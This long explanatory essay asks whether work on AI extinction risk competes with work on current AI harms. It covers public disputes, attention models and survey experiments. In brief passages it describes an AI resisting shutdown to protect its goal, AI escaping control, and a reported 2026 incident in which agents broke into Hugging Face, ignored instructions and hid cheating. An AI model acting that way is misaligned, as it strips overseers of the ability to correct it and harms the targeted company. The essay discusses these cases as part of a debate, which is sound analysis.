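# Do AI safety research and work on current AI harms compete for attention or reinforce each other?

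## The dispute over attention and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people, and some researchers expect later systems to do far greater damage, up to human extinction. Since 2023, the people who work on these two problems have argued in public over whether their efforts compete. Critics of the extinction warnings argue that such warnings draw attention, money and political will away from current harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Others answer that the two efforts do not compete, or that progress on one helps the other.

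### Terms

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Before a company releases a model, for example, a safety team might test whether it gives a novice useful help with designing a pathogen. The definition also covers serious harms that AI causes today, but in this dispute the term mostly means work on severe or future harm.

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* gives the usual example of what could go wrong: a system might try to stop people from switching it off, even if it hated no one, because shutdown would interfere with its assigned goal. Alignment researchers look for training methods that produce systems that let people stop them. Safeguards are measures around a model, such as refusals, filters and access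 limits, that prevent misuse whatever the model's own aims. Even a model that did exactly what its user intended would need them, because a user might intend to kill someone.

Current harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, non-consensual sexual images, fraud, harm to vulnerable users and lost work. A man jailed overnight because police trusted a faulty face-recognition match has suffered one. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* includes a definition that covers any outcome that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The most relevant example here is an AI system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it and then escapes their control.

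The categories overlap, and the labels are also a problem. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that bias in policing software is a safety matter for the people it affects, and that "misalignment" sounds like a euphemism for an unfair decision about someone's job or credit. They also dislike calling current harms "short term", since discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future.

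Some events belong in several categories at once. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents communicated through message boards, violated instructions and covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. The incident was an actual intrusion on a company and a failure to do what the designers intended, and people who fear extinction took it as a warning of worse.

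### How the dispute arose in 2023

The public dispute began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They asked whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". But they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

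The first work in the letter's reference list was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors replied on 31 March in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group critical of the AI industry. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They wrote that imagined digital minds were drawing the discussion away from exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

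The reply overstated one point when it said that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media, just after endorsing the letter's proposal for telling synthetic media from real. The two sides already agreed on some policy but disagreed about which concerns should get the most attention.

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a starker, one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, challenged the word "priority". It argued that a pandemic was still under way and that the war in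 Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

In June the editors of *Nature* sided with the critics. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the AI Now Institute's excerpt from the *Nature* editorial, contains two objections. First, the picture of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out. Both objections are about who gains when the subject is extinction, and neither depends on attention being limited.

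Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", developed that thought in *Scientific American* in August 2023. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay workers. Hanna and Bender contrast these harms with the voluntary commitments that AI executives had made to President Biden that summer, which they call "toothless". They argue that corporate laboratories use talk of existential risk to misdirect regulators. The commitments fit their argument, but they could not show that Biden would have obtained firmer ones if nobody had mentioned extinction.

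### Its return in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post that drew more than 125 million views, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction, a qualification that is easy to miss in the coverage but appears in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

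Within weeks, The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* revived the old objection in an unusual form, arguing that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters". Its example is Lavender, a tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. On this account, the tool did what its operators wanted, so better alignment with their wishes would not have saved anyone. Yet this author, at least, holds both worries, since the article also calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and demands that governments nationalise AI companies.

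In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defended the warnings by responding to the psychologist Steven Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous, and called Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle mentions "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The two men disagree about whether the danger is real. That is a separate question from whether discussing the danger draws attention away from other concerns, which it may or may not do whether the danger is real or imaginary.

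### Four positions

**Talk of existential risk distracts.** Some who hold this view, such as Hanna and Bender, think the risk is a fantasy. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds it while taking the risk seriously. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Axios in an interview published in November (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He complains that the apocalypse is "stealing all the attention" from other things, above all from policy that would steer companies towards using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

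Müller and Spielkamp also take long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. But they object to multiplying even a small chance of extinction by countless future lives, because the result will always outweigh any present injustice. Bender's objection concerns the motives of AI companies. She told the BBC in May 2026 that they are in effect saying "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

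One label therefore covers several claims that need different evidence. A survey could refute Mollick's worry about crowding without providing any evidence about Bender's suspicions of the companies.

**It does not distract.** The philosopher Huw Price asked the editors of *Nature* why we should not care about both existential risk and current harms. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he concedes that time and money are finite, but his main argument is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings therefore has to be very sure they are wrong. He suggests one in ten million, his rough figure for the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept for the whole species. This argument gives existential risk a strong claim to some attention, but it does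 not show that this attention takes none away from current harms.

Others on the safety side dispute the premises of the distraction claim. Bristow and colleagues note disagreement over whether existential risk receives the larger share of resources, and over how far one side's gain is the other's loss. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later used survey experiments to test the part of the claim about public concern.

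**The two causes help each other.** In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 essay for TIME, the young safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Some sceptics reach a similar conclusion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends returning to present concerns, partly because doing so would also guard against longer-term existential risks. Price adds that regulators have to deal with both present and longer-term risks, and that decisions made now may limit people's choices later. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly asked for three American policies to address current and future harms together.

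Most of these arguments are about how work on present harms could help future safety. They leave open whether research on extinction helps people harmed today, such as the person the police wrongly arrested.

**The warnings are sincere but mistaken, and they harm safety work.** Much of the argument in 2026 was about whether the warnings were made in good faith. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which suggests he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

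Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, comes close to this fourth position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against smears and thought him well placed to describe what his colleagues believe. He also told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and wrote that constant focus on it "has made the situation worse" for the many risks he considers real. The Breakthrough Journal essay similarly argues that the drama has overshadowed careful study of how a catastrophe might happen. If these complaints are right, practical safety work suffers as well as work on current harms. People who hear about little except extinction, and then stop believing in it, may not listen to the next warning about cyberattacks, though neither essay settles whether they would react this way.

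Bristow and colleagues report that some people who fear uncontrollable AI also complain about misplaced attention, comparing an exclusive focus on algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Some say that their own colleagues have punished them professionally for raising what they see as the larger danger. Like proponents of the distraction hypothesis, they assume that attention is scarce, but the two groups disagree about who is wasting it.

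### What the two sides might be competing for

"Attention" is too vague to test because it could mean at least five resources: public concern, media space, legislative time, money and researchers. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

According to the data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation, 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That figure measures concern, or how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is whether they name the issue as important without being prompted. Concern has no obvious limit, since respondents can say they are very worried about every issue on a list. But when a pollster asks for the single most important problem, respondents can name only one.

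Front pages and evening broadcasts also have limited room, although the story an AI story displaces may have nothing to do with AI. Critics also object to who gets to speak in the stories that run. In Prospect, Philip Ball repeats Bender's observation that reporters believe industry insiders too readily and put critics, if they include them at all, in the "sceptics box".

Legislators have a limited number of sitting days, but a single bill can deal with both fraud and loss of control. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" would lead lawmakers to neglect the technology in front of them. Müller and Spielkamp give a concrete example of influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good), had a fellowship that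 placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not whether the Senate would otherwise have done more about biased software.

Money raises the same difficulty. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. That sum is a loss to work on current harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there, and a foundation of this kind might have spent it on malaria or pandemics instead. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, and critics complain about how well the safety side recruits on campus. But work on current harms grew out of research on fairness and the social study of technology, while safety research grew largely out of problems of control, so a student who joined one community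 would not necessarily have joined the other.

Every test of the distraction hypothesis needs an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. An experimenter can get one by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and withholding it from everyone else in the study. A researcher working from newspaper archives or grant records has to infer it. Suppose that articles about extinction and articles about deepfakes both double in the same month. The extinction articles may have brought readers to the deepfake articles, or they may have kept editors busy and prevented deepfake coverage from tripling. A new model released that month may also have led reporters to write about both.

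## When two causes compete and when they help each other

The distraction hypothesis rests on an older theory about why some social problems become famous and others stay obscure. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems, and the people promoting them, compete. They called the media and the other places where this competition happens "public arenas", each with a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can hold at once. They added that a problem needs sustained drama to stay in view, and that its growth in one arena promotes its growth in others. Human extinction would do well on both counts, because a story about it is more dramatic than one about tenant-screening software and passes easily from a newspaper to a Senate hearing.

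Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe a hierarchy of problems in which a few become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins.

The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of this competition, in which every issue that joins the public agenda displaces another. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the *New York Times* ran seven or eight stories on its front page. Cable channels and newsletters were adding room for news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they added issues. He thought the most basic limit was in the audience. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, people named four or five on average.

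His equation for the rise and fall of an issue is:

ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

P is the share of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and M is the previous week's coverage of it. Q is the share who name a rival issue, and N is the coverage of that rival. The first term represents people who switch to the issue from rival issues because of its coverage, and the second represents people who switch from the issue to its rivals.

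Zhu tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using sixteen national polls and 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991. News of the war reduced concern about the deficit, and vice versa. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the effect on the economy. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, though two of those four were not statistically significant. The polls asked for the single most important problem, which builds in some of the competition he was trying to detect.

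Current harms from AI might be in the same position as the recession. If a reporter writing about extinction also mentions deepfakes, deepfakes get coverage they would not otherwise have had. Zhu also cites a study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no relation to coverage of the others or reinforced it. Two dangers of the same technology seem more like two diseases than like a war and a budget deficit, but the analogy can't establish how coverage of one danger affects coverage of the other.

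### A small model of attention

Let T be the total attention that goes to the dangers of AI, and s the share of it that goes to existential risk. Current harms get the rest, (1 − s)T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 100 and s is 10%, so current harms get 90. Then a wave of warnings about existential risk raises s to 40%. If T stays at 100, attention to current harms falls to 60, as the critics fear. To keep it at 90, T must rise to 150, because 0.6 × 150 = 90.

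If total attention (T) grows from 100 units to 150 while existential risk's portion grows from 10 to 60, current harms still get 90 units, because all of existential risk's gain is new attention. With the same 60% share, current harms would drop to 78 units if T grew only to 130, even though AI's dangers as a whole would be getting more attention than ever. If T grew to 200, current harms would get 120 units, and critics would be complaining about their smaller share even though the amount had grown.

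A before-and-after comparison can still be misleading. Suppose that without any talk of extinction, ChatGPT would have pushed T to 150 while s stayed at 10%. Current harms would then have had 135 units. They still have their original 90, but that is 45 fewer than they would have had without the warnings.

How far T can grow depends on the resource. It can grow even on a front page or in a legislature's calendar, at the expense of subjects other than AI. It is most limited where someone has already set aside a fixed amount of space or time for AI, such as the agenda of an AI summit, the one AI bill a committee has time for this session, or the week of a newspaper's only AI reporter. Money can grow faster because new donors may arrive, although a foundation with a fixed AI budget has to choose between the two causes. The supply of trained researchers is nearly fixed for a year or two but can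 multiply over ten. Expressed concern may be the easiest to expand, unless the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that worry about one threat lowers worry about others, holds for AI.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected the distraction claims that critics had made in editorials, blogs and interviews and rebuilt them as a formal argument. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so it is worth checking how strong a version they chose. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

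1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders focus legislative proposals on possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

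Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but nothing in the list explains why the four effects would leave less for current harms. Blake Richards and three co-authors had offered an explanation in Noema. Governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention concentrates on the same few subjects. And rules written for a future superintelligence may suit present problems badly. For example, limiting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

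Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any part of premise 1. On investment (1a), they accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. That is plausible, but neither they nor the critics have tested their explanations. Swoboda and colleagues add that extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk.

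On executives (1b), they point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions while playing down risks. The tobacco and energy examples show that companies can have great influence without predicting an apocalypse, but such predictions may still have given AI executives extra influence.

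Their main example against 1c is weak. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. But he could hardly have responded to customer complaints about a product by talking about superintelligence. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, is a better counterexample, because he made the distraction argument and said that current problems deserved full attention. The *Noema* essay also has a Google vice-president among its four authors. Senior people at AI companies have therefore argued both sides, which makes it hard to treat the warnings as an industry strategy.

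Swoboda and colleagues argue against 1d by citing California Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He evidently considered both subjects, but the vetoed bill had already taken up legislators' time.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on carrying capacity. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that existential risk has so many possible causes that discussing it brings other dangers into the conversation. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on removing toxic and biased material from a training dataset, which a colleague worried about extinction might consider ineffective. In the model, premise 2 holds if T is nearly fixed and fails if T grows enough. Finding out which happened after 2023 requires measurement, and Swoboda and colleagues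 describe their own evidence, which ends in 2024, as only suggestive.

### When a diversion would be a mistake

Even if someone proved that existential risk had diverted attention from current harms, whether that was bad would depend on how large each risk is, as Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of AI companies, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, the 30 units that current harms lost in the first version of the model were wasted. But if AI might kill everyone within decades, moving those units could have been correct, and 40 units for existential risk might still be too few.

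Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, concludes that the critics should explain why the arguments for existential risk fail, and complains that they rarely do. He has a point, because many of them present distraction as bad in itself. But the choice depends on marginal returns, meaning how much additional effort would achieve on each side, as well as on the size of the risk, because money spent on an enormous danger does no good if the danger stays as large as before.

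### Ways to help and ways to do damage

Häggström describes the hopeful case with two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field, C. More attention to A may convince people that C as a whole is important. If enough of their new interest spills over to B, B gains from A's publicity. In the model, this is growth in T.

The causes can also help each other when T stays the same, because some work counts for both. A regulator with the legal power and staff to inspect a model before release could check it for both racial bias and dangerous knowledge of pathogens. Suppose half of all attention to existential risk also counted toward current harms. Current harms would start with 95 units instead of 90, and when s rose to 40%, T would have to reach only about 119 to keep them at 95. If all of it counted toward both, the rise in s would not reduce the attention to current harms.

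The two causes also share political allies. Häggström thinks both camps have a natural opponent in AI accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. He quotes Scott Alexander's remark from December 2022, after users had learned to trick ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards. Alexander said that neither the people who want less racist AI nor the people who fear being killed by AI will get what they want until AI companies know how to control their systems.

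The alliance has been hard to form. At a public debate in June 2023 on whether existential risk from AI is real, the AI critic Melanie Mitchell argued alongside Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Émile Torres, another critic, treats AI safety and accelerationism as branches of one movement. On this view, even those who call for a slowdown will join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström admits that the heads of the leading laboratories lend this view some support, since they sign warnings and race ahead anyway.

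Open hostility could leave both causes worse off. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warn that policymakers who watch experts quarrel in public may start to treat them as rival interest groups. If the resulting loss of credibility cut T from 150 to 60 while s stayed at 40%, existential risk would get 24 units instead of 60, and current harms would get 36 instead of 90. Stix and Maas cite nanotechnology, where a bitter public dispute in 2003 between Drexler and Smalley, two leading figures, reduced the field to a caricature. They contrast it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists working on recombinant DNA agreed on shared safety standards. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity caused the success or that division caused the failure, and Stix and Maas say only that it "may have contributed".

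A divided field also makes it easier for companies to set the agenda. Stix and Maas thought other groups might organise faster and establish their own view of AI among the public, and they noticed that discussion was already shifting towards competition and arms races. A company facing two sets of critics could cite the dangers of future systems to oppose a proposed rule on biased hiring software, then cite the urgency of present harms to oppose a proposed limit on training larger models.

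### Current harms as a path to catastrophe

In the model so far, existential risk and current harms are separate subjects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they may be stages of the same process. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, meaning an abrupt catastrophe typically caused by a superintelligent system. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's institutions over time until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

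Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, perhaps as an error in a single AI system, and spreads through connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Feedback enlarges it, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Eventually the system reaches a threshold beyond which a small disturbance produces a large change.

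Her illustration is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. She names it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what has happened, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

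If something like this is possible, a person who works to reduce deepfakes or mass surveillance is also working on existential risk, and s understates how much attention existential risk receives. Abandoning such work for the sake of the long-term future would then also be a mistake.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but it did not cause an unrecoverable collapse. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the complexity is realistic and requires better monitoring, but she leaves thresholds, probabilities and simulations to future work. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to investigate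 how current harms combine, but a much weaker reason to believe that any particular harm is pushing the world towards collapse. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications.

Accepting Kasirzadeh's argument would not end the competition for resources either. To guard against decisive risk, she wants centralised control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. To guard against accumulative risk, she wants a network of sector-by-sector monitors. She also asks for "equal attention" to the two in safety research. If the research budget is fixed, that would mean taking funding from some people who now study superintelligence.

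### Two proposals for reconciliation

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed that researchers should bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI. According to Häggström, they stressed the continuities between the two fields and the grey areas where they meet. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite them to support a stronger claim, that most work that might help prevent extinction is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. For example, engineers working out how to make a driverless car reliable might learn something that also applies to far more powerful systems. Fairness and accountability could also become matters of survival once AI systems have enough influence over the world.

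Critch and Krueger also raise the main objection. A technique may work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones, and people who have watched it succeed for years may trust it when they should not. Work on current problems would then increase existential risk by creating a false sense of security. The case that current work helps with later risks is therefore only as strong as the evidence that a given method carries over to stronger systems. Critch and Krueger treat identifying those methods as a separate research problem.

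Stix and Maas propose that the two camps cooperate without first agreeing about the problem. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure but not on their reasons for it. Such an agreement makes sense when the dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached one. For AI, Stix and Maas suggest four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. On the last of these, both camps could support the same transparency law, one because it wants to stop companies from exploiting users now and the other because it fears that a future government could use the same tools to lock in its values permanently.

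They acknowledge that an agreement may be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, as when everyone endorses "responsible AI development". They also acknowledge that it may break without warning, because the parties never worked out where their reasons diverge. This could happen with publication norms, the first subject on their list. Both camps might agree that developers should take care over what they release. But someone who fears catastrophic misuse has reason to oppose letting a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download, while someone who fears monopoly and secrecy has reason to support it.

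## Survey experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Public concern is the part of the distraction hypothesis that experimenters can test most directly, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments in 2024. They report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that people who read extinction warnings took existential risk more seriously but did not consistently take current harms less seriously.

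### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about existential risk from AI, each with the article's opening lines. Another read about current harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

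Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability", but came to suspect that it mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

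As expected, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Study 3 also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker.

The table shows how the same headlines about existential risk affected ratings of current harms. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

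| What participants rated about current harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
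| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the paper, concludes that extinction warnings seem to "clearly increase" concern about current harms. That overstates the evidence, because only the first result in the table is significant after adjustment, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi found ambiguous.

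### The negative result in Study 2

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The p-value was below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after it, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

P-values need adjusting because a researcher who tests many hypotheses will find some "effects" by luck. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered (recorded in advance) 69 hypotheses, 27 of them for Study 2. If the headlines had no effect on anything and the 27 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. The simplest correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi's adjusted values are lower than this would produce, so they either used a less strict method or corrected for fewer tests at a time.

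After adjustment, the best estimate from Study 2 is still a fall of 0.42 points, but the evidence has to meet a higher standard to count as an effect. A higher standard usually makes researchers more cautious about their own conclusions, but here it makes the paper's conclusion, that there is no consistent distraction, easier to reach. If the adjusted p-value had been 0.049, the same data would have counted as significant evidence for the critics.

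Study 3, which repeated the impact question, gives a better reason to doubt the fall. It found a rise of 0.11 points (unadjusted p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. The simple average of the two studies' estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points.

The two studies also differed in two ways that might explain their conflicting results, though the published estimates don't show whether either does. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about current harms, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

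Even a real fall in rated impact might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate deepfakes a 7 instead of an 8 because the top of the scale now stands for something worse. That person could still want a law against deepfakes as much as before.

### What the ratings leave open

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about current harms than about existential risk. Participants rated current harms higher on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about the same on impact. As *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, these ratings may mean only that people think extinction is less likely. A homeowner can think a burst pipe far more likely than a fire and still worry more about the fire.

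None of the three measures covers how worried people are or what they want done first. The first two studies did include questions closer to the dispute. Participants were asked how important other societal issues were, ranked outcomes by impact, and were invited to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 added a ranking by likelihood and questions about support for AI policies. The article lists all of these among its 19 outcomes, but its main text gives no estimates for them. According to the introduction, ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses remained top priorities even for people who had read the warnings, but it gives no figures for the rankings.

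The omission matters most for the rankings, which force respondents to choose, and for the importance of other issues. If health care fell in importance, for example, that would suggest that AI's dangers had gained attention at the expense of other subjects. The petition would be less informative, because people worried about biased software and people worried about extinction could both sign a call for responsible development.

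Another limitation is that the control group read nothing about AI. In a newspaper, an extinction story might replace a report on wrongful arrests, and readers would not learn about the arrests. Comparing people who read about extinction with the control group does not measure that loss. The group that read about current harms offers a closer comparison, but the main text does not report a separate estimate for it.

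The experiments also cannot show the effect of reading such headlines every week for three years. Repetition might gradually crowd out other worries, or people might stop noticing the warnings. The participants were also not legislators or grant-makers dividing a fixed budget. Hoes limited her claim in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

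In response to the paper, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, publicly wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. But he added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not what persuaded him. He also distinguished the opinions of individuals from the work of advocacy coalitions. He thinks the fear of distraction has not come true for coalitions either, but he bases that on his reading of American policy since 2023.

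One commenter on the blog post suggested that the result may hold for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for committed members of either camp, some of whom openly dismiss the other side. Another pointed out that a warning about extinction might not reduce concern about bias even if news about bias reduced concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this, since one group read about current harms and then rated existential risks, but the text of their paper gives no estimate of that effect.

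### An hour of argument at Harvard

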